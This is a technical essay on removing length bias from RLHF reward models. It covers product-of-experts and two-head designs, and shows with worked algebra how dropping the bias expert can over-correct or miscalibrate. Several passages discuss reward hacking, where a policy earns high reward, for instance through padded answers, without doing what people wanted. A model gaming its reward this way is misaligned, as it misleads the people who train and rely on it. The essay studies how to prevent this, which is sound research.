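# Over-correction and miscalibration when a reward model is used without the bias expert it was trained with

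## How a reward model is trained with a bias expert that is later dropped

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual method for training a fluent language model to answer the way people want. It needs a score for every answer the model tries, far more than people could give by hand, so a second model, called the reward model, supplies the scores. The language model being trained is called the policy.

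A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair holds one prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a person chose. The model reads the prompt together with one answer and puts out a single number, r. Nobody tells it what that number should be, and only the gap between the two numbers counts. The link between gap and choice is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons (1952). Under it, the log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal the difference between their scores:

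P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's by 0, 1 or 2, the probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 50%, 73% or 88%. Training lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which falls as the chosen answers' scores rise relative to the rejected ones'. Reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then shifts the policy toward answers with high scores. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output has moved from that of the starting model, limits the shift.

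Errors in the scores carry over into the policy, and a preference for long answers is the best-documented error. In the three sets of preference pairs that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied in *A Long Way to Go*, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. The reward models amplified this mild preference. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions, the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. PPO then raised the average answer length there from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary PPO. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may well favor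 long answers too.

Some of a reward model's preference for longer answers is justified, though, because a longer answer often contains more of what the person asked for. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence that part of the correlation between reward and length reflects real content. Any method that removes the effect of length from a reward model has to deal with this mixture of justified preference and bias.

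### Adding two scores and keeping one

The method came from text classification, where one task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Crowd workers who had to write contradicting sentences often just negated the original, so in the training data the word "not" predicts "contradiction", and a classifier can score well by looking for it. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) and *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) proposed nearly the same solution within weeks of each other. Both methods first train a weak model that sees only the suspicious features. They then train the main model in combination with the weak one, so that the main model gains little by learning to rely on the same features. At test time, the main model is used alone.

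The combination is a product of experts: the two models' probabilities multiply, and the result is rescaled to sum to one. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding log-odds, which makes the idea easy to carry over to reward models. Call the model to be kept the main expert, with score m, and the auxiliary model the bias expert, with score b. For each preference pair, both experts score both answers. Training adds the two scores of each answer and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the sums:

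loss = −log σ( [m(chosen) − m(rejected)] + [b(chosen) − b(rejected)] )

Suppose the bias expert scores the chosen answer 0.8 higher than the rejected one, and the main expert scores it 0.5 higher. Alone, the bias expert would give the human choice a probability of 69%, and the main expert would give it 62%. Together, their gaps add to 1.3, which gives a probability of 79%. The human choices constrain only this total, not how it is split between the experts. After training, the bias expert is dropped, and reinforcement learning uses only the main expert's score, m.

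Each pair's gradient on the main expert is proportional to one minus the probability that the two experts jointly give to the human choice. Suppose the main expert still scores both answers equally. This factor is then about 0.05 if the bias expert scores the chosen answer 3 higher than the rejected one, 0.95 if it scores the chosen answer 3 lower, and 0.5 if there is no bias expert. The main expert therefore learns most from the pairs on which the shortcut fails and very little from those on which it works. He et al. derive the same behavior for classifiers. They also expected some loss of accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, partly because the method in effect shrinks the training set, and they found some.

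Clark and colleagues justify the product of experts by assuming that, given the correct label, the biased features are independent of everything else about the example. They tested what happens when this assumption fails. In a synthetic three-way task, they added a marker word that usually indicated the correct label and a second marker that showed when the first was random. Only the main model could see the second marker. When it showed that the first was random, the main model learned to cancel the bias model's output. Used alone on these examples, the main model gave the class indicated by the first marker an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would have given 33%. Length and quality are hardly independent either, so a reward model trained with a length expert could over-correct in the same way.

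### A small expert with noisy inputs

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, extended the product of experts to reward models. Their main expert is a 7-billion-parameter language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The bias expert is a separate model with 560 million parameters. Both train at the same time, unlike in the classifier work, where the weak model was trained first and then kept fixed.

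The loss has no term for length, so three choices are meant to steer the small bias expert toward it. Its size limits what it can represent. Its learning rate is higher than the main expert's, because small models with large learning rates are thought to pick up coarse patterns. The paper describes the rate as typically three times the main expert's, but the listed settings, 8e-6 and 5e-6, give a ratio of 1.6. Random Gaussian noise is also added to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words, which blurs the text's meaning but leaves its length intact. Whether this produces an expert on length and little else has to be tested, especially since the finished bias expert agreed with people almost as often as the main expert did.

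The paper's printed formula defines the combined reward as the softmax of log m plus log b, where m and b are the experts' scores. Scores can be negative, and one of the paper's debiased reward models has an average of −0.422, so the formula cannot be meant literally. Clark and colleagues use the same expression but take logarithms of probabilities. A reimplementation can do the same, using the probability that each expert gives to each answer of the pair. The expression then reduces to the sum of log-odds in the loss above.

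### Two heads on one network

The second design dates from February 2024. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, keep everything in one network and change only its last layer, so that it puts out two numbers: a quality score and a length score. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, as before. A second term then ties the length head to length explicitly:

length term = |ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

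Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, computed over the current batch of training examples, and length is the number of tokens. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score has a correlation of 1 with length and the quality score has a correlation of 0 with length. A third term, the orthogonality penalty, is the absolute value of the dot product between the two heads' weight vectors, which pushes the heads to use different directions of the shared representation. A quality head with all its weights at zero would also satisfy both penalties, so the weights are normalized to rule that out.

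The designs differ in whether the model or the designer identifies the bias. Shen and colleagues leave the small model to discover the length bias by itself, and in principle it could absorb other shallow patterns too. In *ODIN*, the designer specifies length as the feature and measures it, which is safer if length is the right target. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object to this family of methods because a Pearson correlation measures only linear relations. The objection has limited force for ODIN on held-out data from the same source, where the rank correlations between quality score and length were also near zero.

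### The case for dropping the expert

Chen and colleagues want to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. Hacking often exploits spurious rewards, which follow patterns that are easy to spot and have little to do with quality. Their remedy is to have one head of the reward model collect the spurious reward, then drop that head when reinforcement learning begins. The cleaned reward model also needs no length penalties or reward caps, which limit answer length but must each be tuned in every run. Shen and colleagues argue that when a separate expert handles length, the main expert can mainly learn what people meant by their choices. Their bias expert is small, so it adds little computation to training and none afterward.

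Reinforcement learning with PPO produced shorter answers when it used the main expert than when it used an ordinary reward model. The difference was largest for the policy called Alpaca on the HH data, a set of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers from the AI company Anthropic. Its answers averaged 513 before PPO, 689 after PPO with an ordinary reward model and 586 after PPO with the main expert, so the main expert removed somewhat more than half of the growth. The table gives no unit, but these are probably characters, since the policy could write at most 512 tokens and the lengths printed beside the sample answers are character counts. For the other policies, built on the LLaMA and BLOOMZ models, the reduction was far smaller, between 6 and 24 in the same unit.

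Human annotators gave the new Alpaca policy a win rate of 57.47% against the policy from ordinary PPO, counting ties as half. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate was 59.56%. Against the starting model, the new policy's win rate among human annotators was only 54.23%, so ordinary PPO may have made the answers slightly worse, and part of the new policy's advantage may come from avoiding this. The number of samples was small, and Shen and colleagues say that the method reduces length bias but does not necessarily eliminate it.

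*ODIN* uses a more careful comparison. A judge that likes long answers will favor a long-winded policy, so the researchers trained many policies with different settings and compared the best judged quality at each average length. GPT-4 did most of the judging, on 300 open-ended prompts. From 210 tokens upward, the policies trained with the quality head alone scored higher under both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax, even though the rival policies had length penalties, reward caps and a larger search over settings. Eight students also compared ODIN's answers with those from policies of similar average length, trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They preferred ODIN's in every length group, by more as the answers grew longer.

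Later tests by other groups gave less favorable results. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 policies with the method of Shen's group and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks. The method scored 63.14 against 63.31 for an ordinary reward model in one case, and 57.85 against 56.94 in the other. In their preference data the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the method may have had less length bias to correct. Lamparth and colleagues list two disappointing re-tests of ODIN. Bu and colleagues found no advantage over the policy from an ordinary reward model (28% wins, 31% losses), but they compared the policies at a fixed training step, where ODIN's answers were shorter, while the original claim depends on comparing them at equal length. Kim and colleagues got a clearly worse policy, but it was also worse than its own starting model, so the re-implementation may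 have failed. Neither original paper measured whether the policy had taken up other biases in place of length, such as flattery or overconfidence, so Lamparth and colleagues count both successes as uncertified. The two papers are best read as the origin of the practice, with encouraging first results on models that are now old.

Four faults can appear when the main expert is used alone. The first is over-correction, which removes more of length's influence than the part that is bias, so the policy loses points for length or structure that an answer needs. When Bu and colleagues tried two-head separation on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Second, the main expert may lose preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it agrees with the human choice. ODIN's quality head lost about one point overall. Third, the scores may have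 the wrong scale, because training the sum of the experts' scores doesn't guarantee that the main expert's share has a suitable size. Doubling every score doesn't change the rankings, but with a fixed KL penalty it has the same effect as halving the penalty. The fourth fault is leakage, in which the main expert still rewards length indirectly by rewarding lists, headings and repeated caveats, all of which make an answer longer.

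## What the main expert has learned once the bias expert is gone

Suppose a designer trains the bias expert first and then freezes it, as in the original classifier work. Let T be the log-odds of people preferring answer A to answer B, given everything in the two texts. The loss is lowest when the two experts' gaps add up to T on every pair. The frozen expert can't change, so the main expert has to supply the difference:

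m(A) − m(B) = T − [b(A) − b(B)]

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, state the same result for classifiers, where the best main model's probabilities are proportional to the full probabilities divided by the bias expert's. The equation requires plenty of data and a main expert large enough to fit T, but it doesn't require a good bias expert. Any error in b appears in m with its sign reversed, and Xiong and colleagues prove that a bias expert whose confidence is badly wrong can damage the main model.

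### When the remainder is quality

What remains after the subtraction is quality only under the independence assumption of Clark and colleagues. Bayes' rule shows why. Split what the pair contains into the difference in length, l, and everything else, x. The odds that people prefer A are the prior odds, times how much likelier x is when A wins than when B wins, times the same ratio for l once x is known. If l and x are independent given the label, that last ratio no longer depends on x, and the log-odds simply add:

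T = log-odds(A preferred, given x) + log-odds(A preferred, given l)

The general formula also has a term for how common each label is, which vanishes for preference pairs because either answer can be the one called A. An expert that sees only length learns the last term. Subtracting that term leaves the main expert with what everything except length implies about the choice, as the designer wanted.

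The condition requires that, among the pairs in which people chose A, quality is the same on average whether A is shorter or much longer. Length fails this test because an answer that fills in a missing step of a proof is both better and longer.

Several papers acknowledge that a feature treated as a bias can also carry useful information. Shen and colleagues write that length may be correlated with what people really want, and that this can hardly be avoided completely. In work on classifiers, He and colleagues warned that biased features of text often carry useful meaning too, so removing them can hurt prediction. In their view, the bias lies in the feature's relation to the label, not in the feature itself. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, aim to remove the effect of length from process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. Yet they note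 that extremely short steps are less likely to be correct.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) explicitly state a related assumption for reward models, that answers of different lengths have the same true reward on average. Their method needs no bias expert and no training. It adjusts each score from a finished reward model by subtracting the average score of answers of about the same length.

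### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let l be the difference in length between A and B in standard deviations (SD), and let q be the difference in quality in log-odds. Longer answers tend to be better, with q = 0.5l + noise, where the noise is independent of length. People's choices follow q + 0.3l, so the bias is 0.3 per SD of extra length.

An expert that sees only length has no way to separate the two reasons for which longer answers win. It learns both, 0.5l + 0.3l = 0.8l. The main expert is left with

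q + 0.3l − 0.8l = q − 0.5l

The real bias was 0.3, but the subtraction removed 0.8. The table gives the score gaps for three pairs in which A is 2 SD longer than B, with the probability of preferring A in brackets.

| Pair (A is 2 SD longer) | True quality, q | Ordinary reward model, q + 0.3l | Main expert, q − 0.5l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | 0 (50%) | 0.6 (65%) | −1.0 (27%) |
| A better by 1.0 | 1.0 (73%) | 1.6 (83%) | 0 (50%) |
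| A better by 0.6 | 0.6 (65%) | 1.2 (77%) | −0.4 (40%) |

In effect, the main expert grades each answer against others of the same length. When the two answers are equally good, it marks the longer one down heavily, whereas a fair model would score them equally. When A is better by 1.0, the main expert gives it no credit, because answers of its length are usually better by exactly that much. In the last row, the better answer gets the lower score because it is slightly worse than is typical for its length. A policy trained on the main expert could gain by cutting 1 SD of length, even if that lowered quality by up to 0.5.

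In general, if quality rises by a per SD of length and the bias is c per SD, the length expert learns (a + c)l and the main expert learns q − a·l. The main expert's error per SD of length is therefore −a, compared with +c for an ordinary reward model. The over-correction depends only on how strongly length and quality go together, not on the size of the bias. By this measure the main expert is closer to the truth than an ordinary reward model only if c is greater than a. In the example c is smaller than a, so the main expert is further from the truth.

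The method of Huang and colleagues gives the same result. An ordinary reward model that scores q + 0.3l gives an average score gap of 0.8l at each difference in length, so subtracting the average again leaves q − 0.5l. Even so, a variant that also includes a fixed length penalty raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average across 33 reward models, and the worst loss was about 1 point. The most biased models gained the most, as we would expect from comparing a and c, because removing too much bias still helps when the original bias was large. These gains don't show that long answers are no better than short ones.

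### Joint training leaves the split open

A frozen expert settles what the main expert must learn. In the two reward-model designs, which train both experts together, the human choices fix only the sum. In the example, every pair of experts of the form

main expert: q + k·l, bias expert: (0.3 − k)·l

has the same loss, whatever the value of k. With k = 0 the main expert is exactly right. With k = 0.3 it is an ordinary reward model and the bias expert contributes nothing. With k = −0.5 it is the over-corrected model from the table. Nothing in the preference loss favors one over another.

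Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. It arises in semi-structured regression, where a model adds a simple linear term to the output of a neural network and both take the same feature as input. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023) discusses the standard remedy of orthogonalizing the network, which removes the feature's linear effect from the network's output. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that this makes the linear term unique.

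The software paper *deepregression* (2021) demonstrates the effect on 1,000 simulated points with y = 2x + noise. Both the linear term and the network receive x, and with orthogonalization the linear term recovers the coefficient of 2. This works because x has an effect of 2 and nothing else in the data varies with it. Orthogonalization gives the linear term everything that varies with the feature, which for length in the example is 0.8 rather than 0.3.

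Without such a rule, the details of training determine how the two experts divide the length bias. Suppose each expert has a coefficient for length, both coefficients start at zero, and training uses plain gradient descent. The two coefficients always receive the same gradient, so they share the final 0.3 in proportion to their learning rates. With the rates that Shen and colleagues list, 5e-6 for the main expert and 8e-6 for the bias expert, the main expert would end at q + 0.12l, which is under-correction. Now suppose the designer first trains the bias expert alone, to 0.8l, and then trains both together. The coefficients must fall by 0.5 in total, and the main expert's share of that fall is 0.19. It ends at q − 0.19l, which is over-correction, even though the data, the loss and the learning rates are the same.

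Real networks with adaptive optimizers won't reproduce these figures. Shen and colleagues' bias expert also receives a blurred version of the text, not just its length, so it can learn part of q too. But the example shows that a designer can't tell from the loss alone which way the main expert will err.

There is some evidence that the split between the main model and the bias model shifts in practice when training doesn't fix it. Clark and colleagues tried a variant that also learned how much weight to give the frozen bias model on each example. Sometimes the weight went to zero and the main model learned the bias itself, so they added a penalty to keep the bias model in use.

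*ODIN* closes the gap with its correlation penalty. Its researchers cite an earlier result that unsupervised training can't separate the factors behind data without assumptions built into the model and the data. In the example, the covariance between q + k·l and l is (0.5 + k) times the variance of l, which is zero only when k = −0.5. The length head then gives 0.8l, which correlates perfectly with length, as the penalty asks. So the penalty selects the same over-corrected split as the frozen expert. Since the preference loss is equal for every k, even a small weight on the penalty is enough to decide the matter. (*ODIN* computes its correlations over single answers and not over differences within pairs, but the algebra carries over if quality rises with length in the same way.)

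Zheng and colleagues recently compared joint and separate training. Their joint version penalizes correlation between step length and the reward model's score, and rewards correlation between step length and the bias estimator's output. Unlike the designs above, theirs keeps the estimator and uses it to correct the final score. They used each reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions written by Meta's language model Llama 3 70B for each problem in two mathematics sets. Average accuracy was 57.9% with the ordinary reward model, 60.1% with a separately trained estimator and 61.5% with joint training. With solutions from two smaller models, joint training beat separate training by only 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points.

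A zero-correlation penalty evidently did no harm there, probably because a step's length is a weak predictor of whether it is correct, so a is small. The same experiment included Shen and colleagues' product of experts, which raised accuracy by 1.3 points on the Llama solutions and lowered it by 1.9 and 0.9 points on the other two sets.

### Why zero correlation is not zero effect

In the example, the main expert's score is q − 0.5l, which is the noise term. The noise is unrelated to length by construction, so the score's correlation with length is exactly zero. Yet adding 1 SD of length at constant quality lowers the score by 0.5. The correct reward model, which scores q itself, has a correlation of 0.45 with length if the noise has an SD of 1. A test that accepts only models with zero correlation would therefore accept the over-corrected model and reject the correct one.

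Developers use such tests. Huang and colleagues treat a weak correlation between reward and length as a sign of good calibration, and on RewardBench they cut the average absolute rank correlation from 0.293 to 0.023. Zheng and colleagues define length bias as an effect, the change in a score when length varies and meaning and correctness stay fixed, but they penalize a correlation. In the test data for *ODIN*, the chosen answer was the longer one in 66% of pairs. Unless bias explains all of the excess over 50%, an accurate reward model's scores should show some correlation with length.

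Length correlates with score when the longer answers in a collection get higher scores, whereas the effect of length is the change in one answer's score when only its length changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) built a method around this distinction and documented the converse error, a correlation without an effect. They took a sentiment classifier, whose scores should not depend on length, and resampled film reviews so that long ones were increasingly often positive. The effect of length estimated by comparing long and short reviews then grew, while the effect estimated from rewritten reviews stayed near zero. For several leading reward models, too, simple comparisons gave much larger estimates of the length effect than rewrites did. An ordinary reward model may therefore have less length bias to remove than its correlation suggests, which makes over-correction more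 likely.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) derives what ordinary data should show if a predictor is unaffected by some feature, which depends on what causes what. When the text causes the label, as it does when people read two answers and then choose, there are two cases. If a hidden common cause links the feature and the label, the prediction should be independent of the feature overall. If the link comes from how the examples were selected, and is purely spurious, the prediction should be independent of the feature only among examples with the same label. Enforcing the wrong kind of independence "may throw away more information than is required".

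Even the right kind is necessary but not sufficient. For length it may not be necessary, because the causal diagrams behind the theorem have no arrow from content to the unwanted feature. Answers are often long because there is much to say, so the scores of a model that rewards only content will correlate with length even though padding doesn't affect them.

Pooling pairs from many prompts also hides how the effect of length on the score differs between prompts. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that the right influence of length depends on the question. Someone who asks for a simple explanation usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants just the answer. Suppose that extra length adds 1.0 of quality per SD on half the prompts and nothing on the other half. The average is still 0.5, so the main expert still learns q − 0.5l.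 Its score now rises with length by 0.5 per SD on the first half and falls by 0.5 on the second, but the pooled correlation is zero. When Bu and colleagues trained a model in the style of *ODIN*, they judged it over-corrected even though its rank correlation with length was only −0.067.

The Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so it leaves each prompt's average score unconstrained. A model can therefore bring the pooled correlation between score and length to zero by scoring all answers low on prompts that attract long ones, while still preferring the longer of any two answers to the same prompt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) warn that correcting a pooled statistic may not correct how a model chooses among answers to one prompt. Their correction, which removes a length-related direction from the reward model's activations, reduced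 the average absolute correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 across five reward models. It did better on this measure than the method of Huang and colleagues.

### Yes-or-no labels and curved biases

So far the example has assumed that we can observe people's log-odds. Real data contain only one choice per pair, in which A wins with probability σ(q + 0.3l). An expert given only length has to average these probabilities over all pairs with the same length difference, including some where A is much better and some where it is much worse, and this pulls the probabilities toward 50%. If the noise in quality has an SD of 1, the best length expert learns about 0.67l instead of 0.8l, and the main expert learns q − 0.37l. The three pairs in the table then score −0.74, 0.26 and −0.14. The main expert still penalizes padding and still scores the worse answer higher in the last pair, but both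 effects are smaller.

The main expert's correlation with length is now about +0.13, but the effect of length at constant quality is −0.37. Someone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that some preference for length remained and might remove still more. Fein and colleagues report the same combination in a current reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B. Its scores have a rank correlation of +0.267 with length on the benchmark RewardBench 2, but they list it among the newer, over-corrected models, which can prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. The two findings come from different data, and the model's correction came from curated training data rather than a bias expert, so averaging can't explain the combination there. Fein and colleagues say their target is "not global length neutrality" but the absence of length-driven differences when correctness is fixed.

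With yes-or-no labels, the two designs also no longer give the same result. Under joint training with the penalty from *ODIN*, the sum of the experts can still fit q + 0.3l in full, and zero correlation still requires k = −0.5, so the over-correction stays at 0.5. With the frozen expert, it is 0.37. Even when quality and length are unrelated, the frozen expert learns only about 0.25l and leaves 0.05l of the bias behind, because quality and length can be independent overall without being independent given the label. Among the answers that people chose, the shorter ones had to win on quality, so length and quality are negatively correlated within that group.

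The shape of the bias doesn't change the main expert either. Let B always have average length, so that l describes A alone, and suppose that people favor extra length by 0.3 per SD within 1 SD of the average, and that this bias levels off beyond that. If we ignore the averaging just described, a flexible length expert learns this curve along with the 0.5l, and the main expert is again q − 0.5l.

A penalty on the Pearson correlation handles the curve less well. If lengths follow a normal distribution, the length head becomes a straight line with a slope of about 0.705, and the main expert is left with the difference between that line and the curve. At equal quality, the main expert deducts 0.20 from an answer that is 0.5 SD longer and 1.11 from one that is 2 SD longer, while the flexible expert would deduct 0.25 and 1.0. The correlation with length is zero in both cases.

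Methods that allow for a curve, such as the local regression of Huang and colleagues, fix only the leftover bias. The real link between length and quality may also be curved, with the first few paragraphs adding much and later ones little. A flexible bias expert learns that curve as readily as it learns the curve in the bias, so the main expert loses it.

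## Checking the bias expert before relying on it

The main expert learns what the bias expert does not, so a designer should check what the bias expert has learned before training the main expert with it. The bias expert can be overconfident, giving the longer answer more probability than length alone justifies. It can also learn more than the bias, and dropping it then removes part of the quality signal.

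### Overconfidence

Xiong and colleagues prove two theorems about a bias expert that stays frozen while the main model trains. The proofs need the independence assumption of Clark and colleagues. Length doesn't satisfy that assumption, so the theorems are a useful guide for reward models, but their results aren't guaranteed to hold.

According to one theorem about how well the debiasing works, once the bias expert's calibration error passes a certain threshold, the main expert agrees less and less often with the unbiased evidence as the error grows. If people preferred the longer answer in only 70% of all the pairs where the bias expert gave it a 90% chance of being preferred, the bias expert's calibration error on those pairs is 20 percentage points.

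In log-odds, a probability of 90% is 2.20 and 70% is 0.85, so the main expert's score gap is 1.35 too low for the longer answer. The main expert therefore prefers the shorter answer whenever the rest of the evidence favors the longer one by less than 1.35 (a probability of 79%). If the rest of the evidence were always stronger than that, the error would do no harm, which is why there is a threshold. The threshold is lower when the right label is less certain. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so the threshold is probably low for reward models.

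The other theorem concerns accuracy on data like the training data, where the best possible prediction uses all the evidence, including the bias. The main expert reverses this prediction exactly when the bias expert gives the predicted answer more probability than the full evidence does. Suppose the full evidence gives answer A a probability of 0.70 and the bias expert gives it 0.80. Dividing the full-evidence odds (2.33) by the bias expert's odds (4) gives odds of 0.58, a probability of 0.37, so the main expert prefers B. If the bias expert instead gives A 0.65, the resulting probability is 0.56 and the main expert still prefers A.

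A reversal isn't always a mistake. If length alone makes A 80% likely, the rest of the evidence must point to B, and a debiased model should prefer B. But if length alone justifies only 65%, the rest of the evidence favors A, and the reversal comes entirely from the expert's overconfidence. Such a reversal lowers accuracy without removing any bias. This is why Xiong and colleagues expect that calibrating an overconfident expert can improve accuracy on both biased and unbiased data.

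### Fit, calibrate, debias

Their remedy adds a stage between the usual two: after training the bias expert, the designer corrects its probabilities before training the main model against it. They tried two corrections. Temperature scaling divides the expert's raw outputs (its logits) by a single fitted number. A number above 1 makes the expert less confident, but the most probable label never changes. Dirichlet calibration applies a fitted linear map to the logarithms of all the class probabilities. It is more flexible and can change which label is most probable.

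The main tests used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may imply the second, contradict it or do neither. Pairs that share many words are usually labeled as implication, so one bias expert used only word-overlap features. HANS is a challenge set on which relying on overlap leads to errors. A BERT classifier trained without debiasing scored 84.2% in-distribution and 61.2% on HANS. The table shows the product of experts' scores with three bias experts, before and after Dirichlet calibration, averaged over five runs.

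| Bias expert | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Challenge-set accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (overconfident) | 82.8 → 84.1 | 68.1 → 70.7 (HANS) |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples (overconfident) | 80.7 → 82.3 | 69.0 → 70.7 (HANS) |
| Second sentence only (underconfident) | 83.2 → 82.7 | 76.8 → 77.6 (pairs that defy the usual wording cues) |

Calibrating the overlap expert recovered nearly all the in-distribution accuracy lost to debiasing, a gain well outside the variation between runs. The gain on HANS is less certain because the uncalibrated runs had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Dirichlet calibration also raised the expert's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so some of the benefit may come from better accuracy as well as better calibration. Temperature scaling isolates the effect of calibration better because it doesn't change the expert's accuracy. It gave 83.9% in-distribution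 and 69.1% on HANS, a smaller improvement in the same direction.

The expert trained on 2,000 examples is the closest of the three to Shen and colleagues' design, because it wasn't given a specific bias to detect. It was also overconfident, and calibrating it helped about as much.

The expert that saw only the second sentence was underconfident. Calibration made it more confident, so its evidence exceeded the full evidence more often. In-distribution accuracy fell as a result, as the theorem predicts. The gain on the challenge set was well within the variation between runs, and there was no gain on a second challenge set.

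Xiong and colleagues also set the temperature by hand, from 0.7 to 1.5, and in-distribution accuracy rose as the bias expert became less confident. Choosing the temperature to maximize that accuracy would be a mistake, because at a very high temperature the bias expert contributes nothing and the main model becomes an ordinary biased one. The temperature should make the bias expert's probabilities match the observed choices, regardless of the effect on the main model's accuracy.

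These results are all from classifiers. Calibration gave inconsistent improvements on images, which the researchers attribute to image labels being less open to dispute than judgments about language. Preferences are closer to the language tasks in this respect. Their analysis does not cover joint training, which both reward-model designs use.

The order of the answers in a preference pair is arbitrary, so a calibration has to treat them alike. With two labels, this constraint reduces Dirichlet calibration to temperature scaling, so the more flexible method offers no extra gain here.

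The more serious difference is that a calibrated expert can learn more than the real bias. In the invented example, the real bias was 0.3l, but a calibrated length expert learns 0.8l (ignoring the averaging over yes-or-no labels). An overconfident expert that had learned 1.2l would leave the main expert with q − 0.9l. A temperature of 1.5 would bring the main expert back to q − 0.5l, which is better but still over-corrected. An underconfident expert that had learned 0.4l would leave q − 0.1l, which is almost right, and calibrating it would make the main expert worse. The calibrated slope is best treated as an upper limit, because a steeper expert subtracts too much whether the target is the calibrated slope or the real bias, while a flatter one may be what the designer wants.

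### Learning more than the bias

A bias expert that reads the text can also learn quality that has nothing to do with length. If a frozen bias expert has learned the full score, q + 0.3l, the main expert's best score gap is zero on every pair. The problem is harder to notice in joint training. If the bias expert learns a share s of the full score, the main expert keeps (1 − s)(q + 0.3l), which ranks all answers exactly as an ordinary reward model does. The main expert's scores are smaller but have the same length bias relative to quality, and the loss is just as low.

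The ablations of Shen and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in their experiments. On the HH data, an ordinary reward model built on BLOOMZ agreed with people on 66.94% of test pairs. In the first variant of their method, the bias expert reached 66.73% and the main expert 67.11%. In the second, they reached 66.58% and 67.53%. The table labels the first variant "without" the product of experts and the second "without" input noise, but the first label can't be right, because that run has a bias expert. The text credits both techniques with an improvement, so "without" probably should be "with". If so, the noise that was supposed to hide the meaning of the text lowered the bias expert's accuracy by only 0.15 points.

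An expert that scores 66.7% must be using something besides length, because a pure length rule would do much worse. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a test set drawn from the same HH data. The chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so always preferring the longer answer would score about 58%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise reports that length alone separates chosen from rejected answers only weakly.

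The effect of model size also suggests that the bias expert learned more than length. Its accuracy rose from 56.4% with 560 million parameters to 59.3%, 62.3% and then 66.7% with 7.1 billion, whereas a length rule uses one number per answer and doesn't need billions of parameters. The main expert's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 67.5% over the same range of sizes and was never more than one percentage point higher than the bias expert's.

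The paper's setup specifies a bias expert with 560 million parameters, but the 66.7% in the other ablation matches only the largest size, so it isn't clear which size the reinforcement learning runs used. The small expert's 56.4% is about what length alone would give, but that doesn't prove it relied only on length. A main expert of the same size did hardly better, so the small expert may just have been a weak reward model.

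Shen and colleagues also trained a policy on the bias expert alone. On prompts from rm-static, a dataset derived from HH, its answers averaged 713 in length, against 721 for the policy trained on an ordinary reward model. All four reward models built on LLaMA and BLOOMZ scored the expert's policy higher. Because the answers were about equally long, the expert is very unlikely to have learned only length. It is unclear what else it learned, but it may have been other shallow patterns that these four reward models share, since a fifth, built on GPT-J, scored the expert's policy below even its starting model. On the HH prompts the scores were mixed.

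Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of input noise more directly, on process reward models for mathematics. Their bias estimator reads a corrupted text, in which noise moves each token's number in the vocabulary list by up to five places. Without the noise, accuracy in picking the best of 16 solutions fell from 49.2% to 47.2% on one problem set and from 73.8% to 71.4% on the other, and the solutions picked were longer. They attribute this to "semantic leakage", meaning that the estimator had started to use the content of the steps, and concede that some leakage may remain even with noise. Two or three times as much noise worked about as well as the standard amount. The drop on the first set is only 10 problems out of 500, and their method keeps the estimator for scoring, so the test doesn't measure the main model on its own.

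### Restricting the expert to length

The simplest protection is to show the expert only the answer's length. Zhao and colleagues do this with FiMi-RM, which starts from an ordinary reward model with its length bias intact. A small fitting model then receives only the number of tokens in an answer, expanded into 32 features the way transformers encode word positions. It learns to maximize the correlation between its output and the reward model's score. In the last stage, the reward model trains on preferences again with a penalty on its correlation with the fitting model's output, and training alternates between the two models every eight steps. Policies that used the resulting reward model did better in length-controlled comparisons.

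FiMi-RM is not a product of experts, since the fitting model's output never enters the preference loss. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the fitting model can't be overconfident. It also can't learn any quality unrelated to length, because the text is not part of its input.

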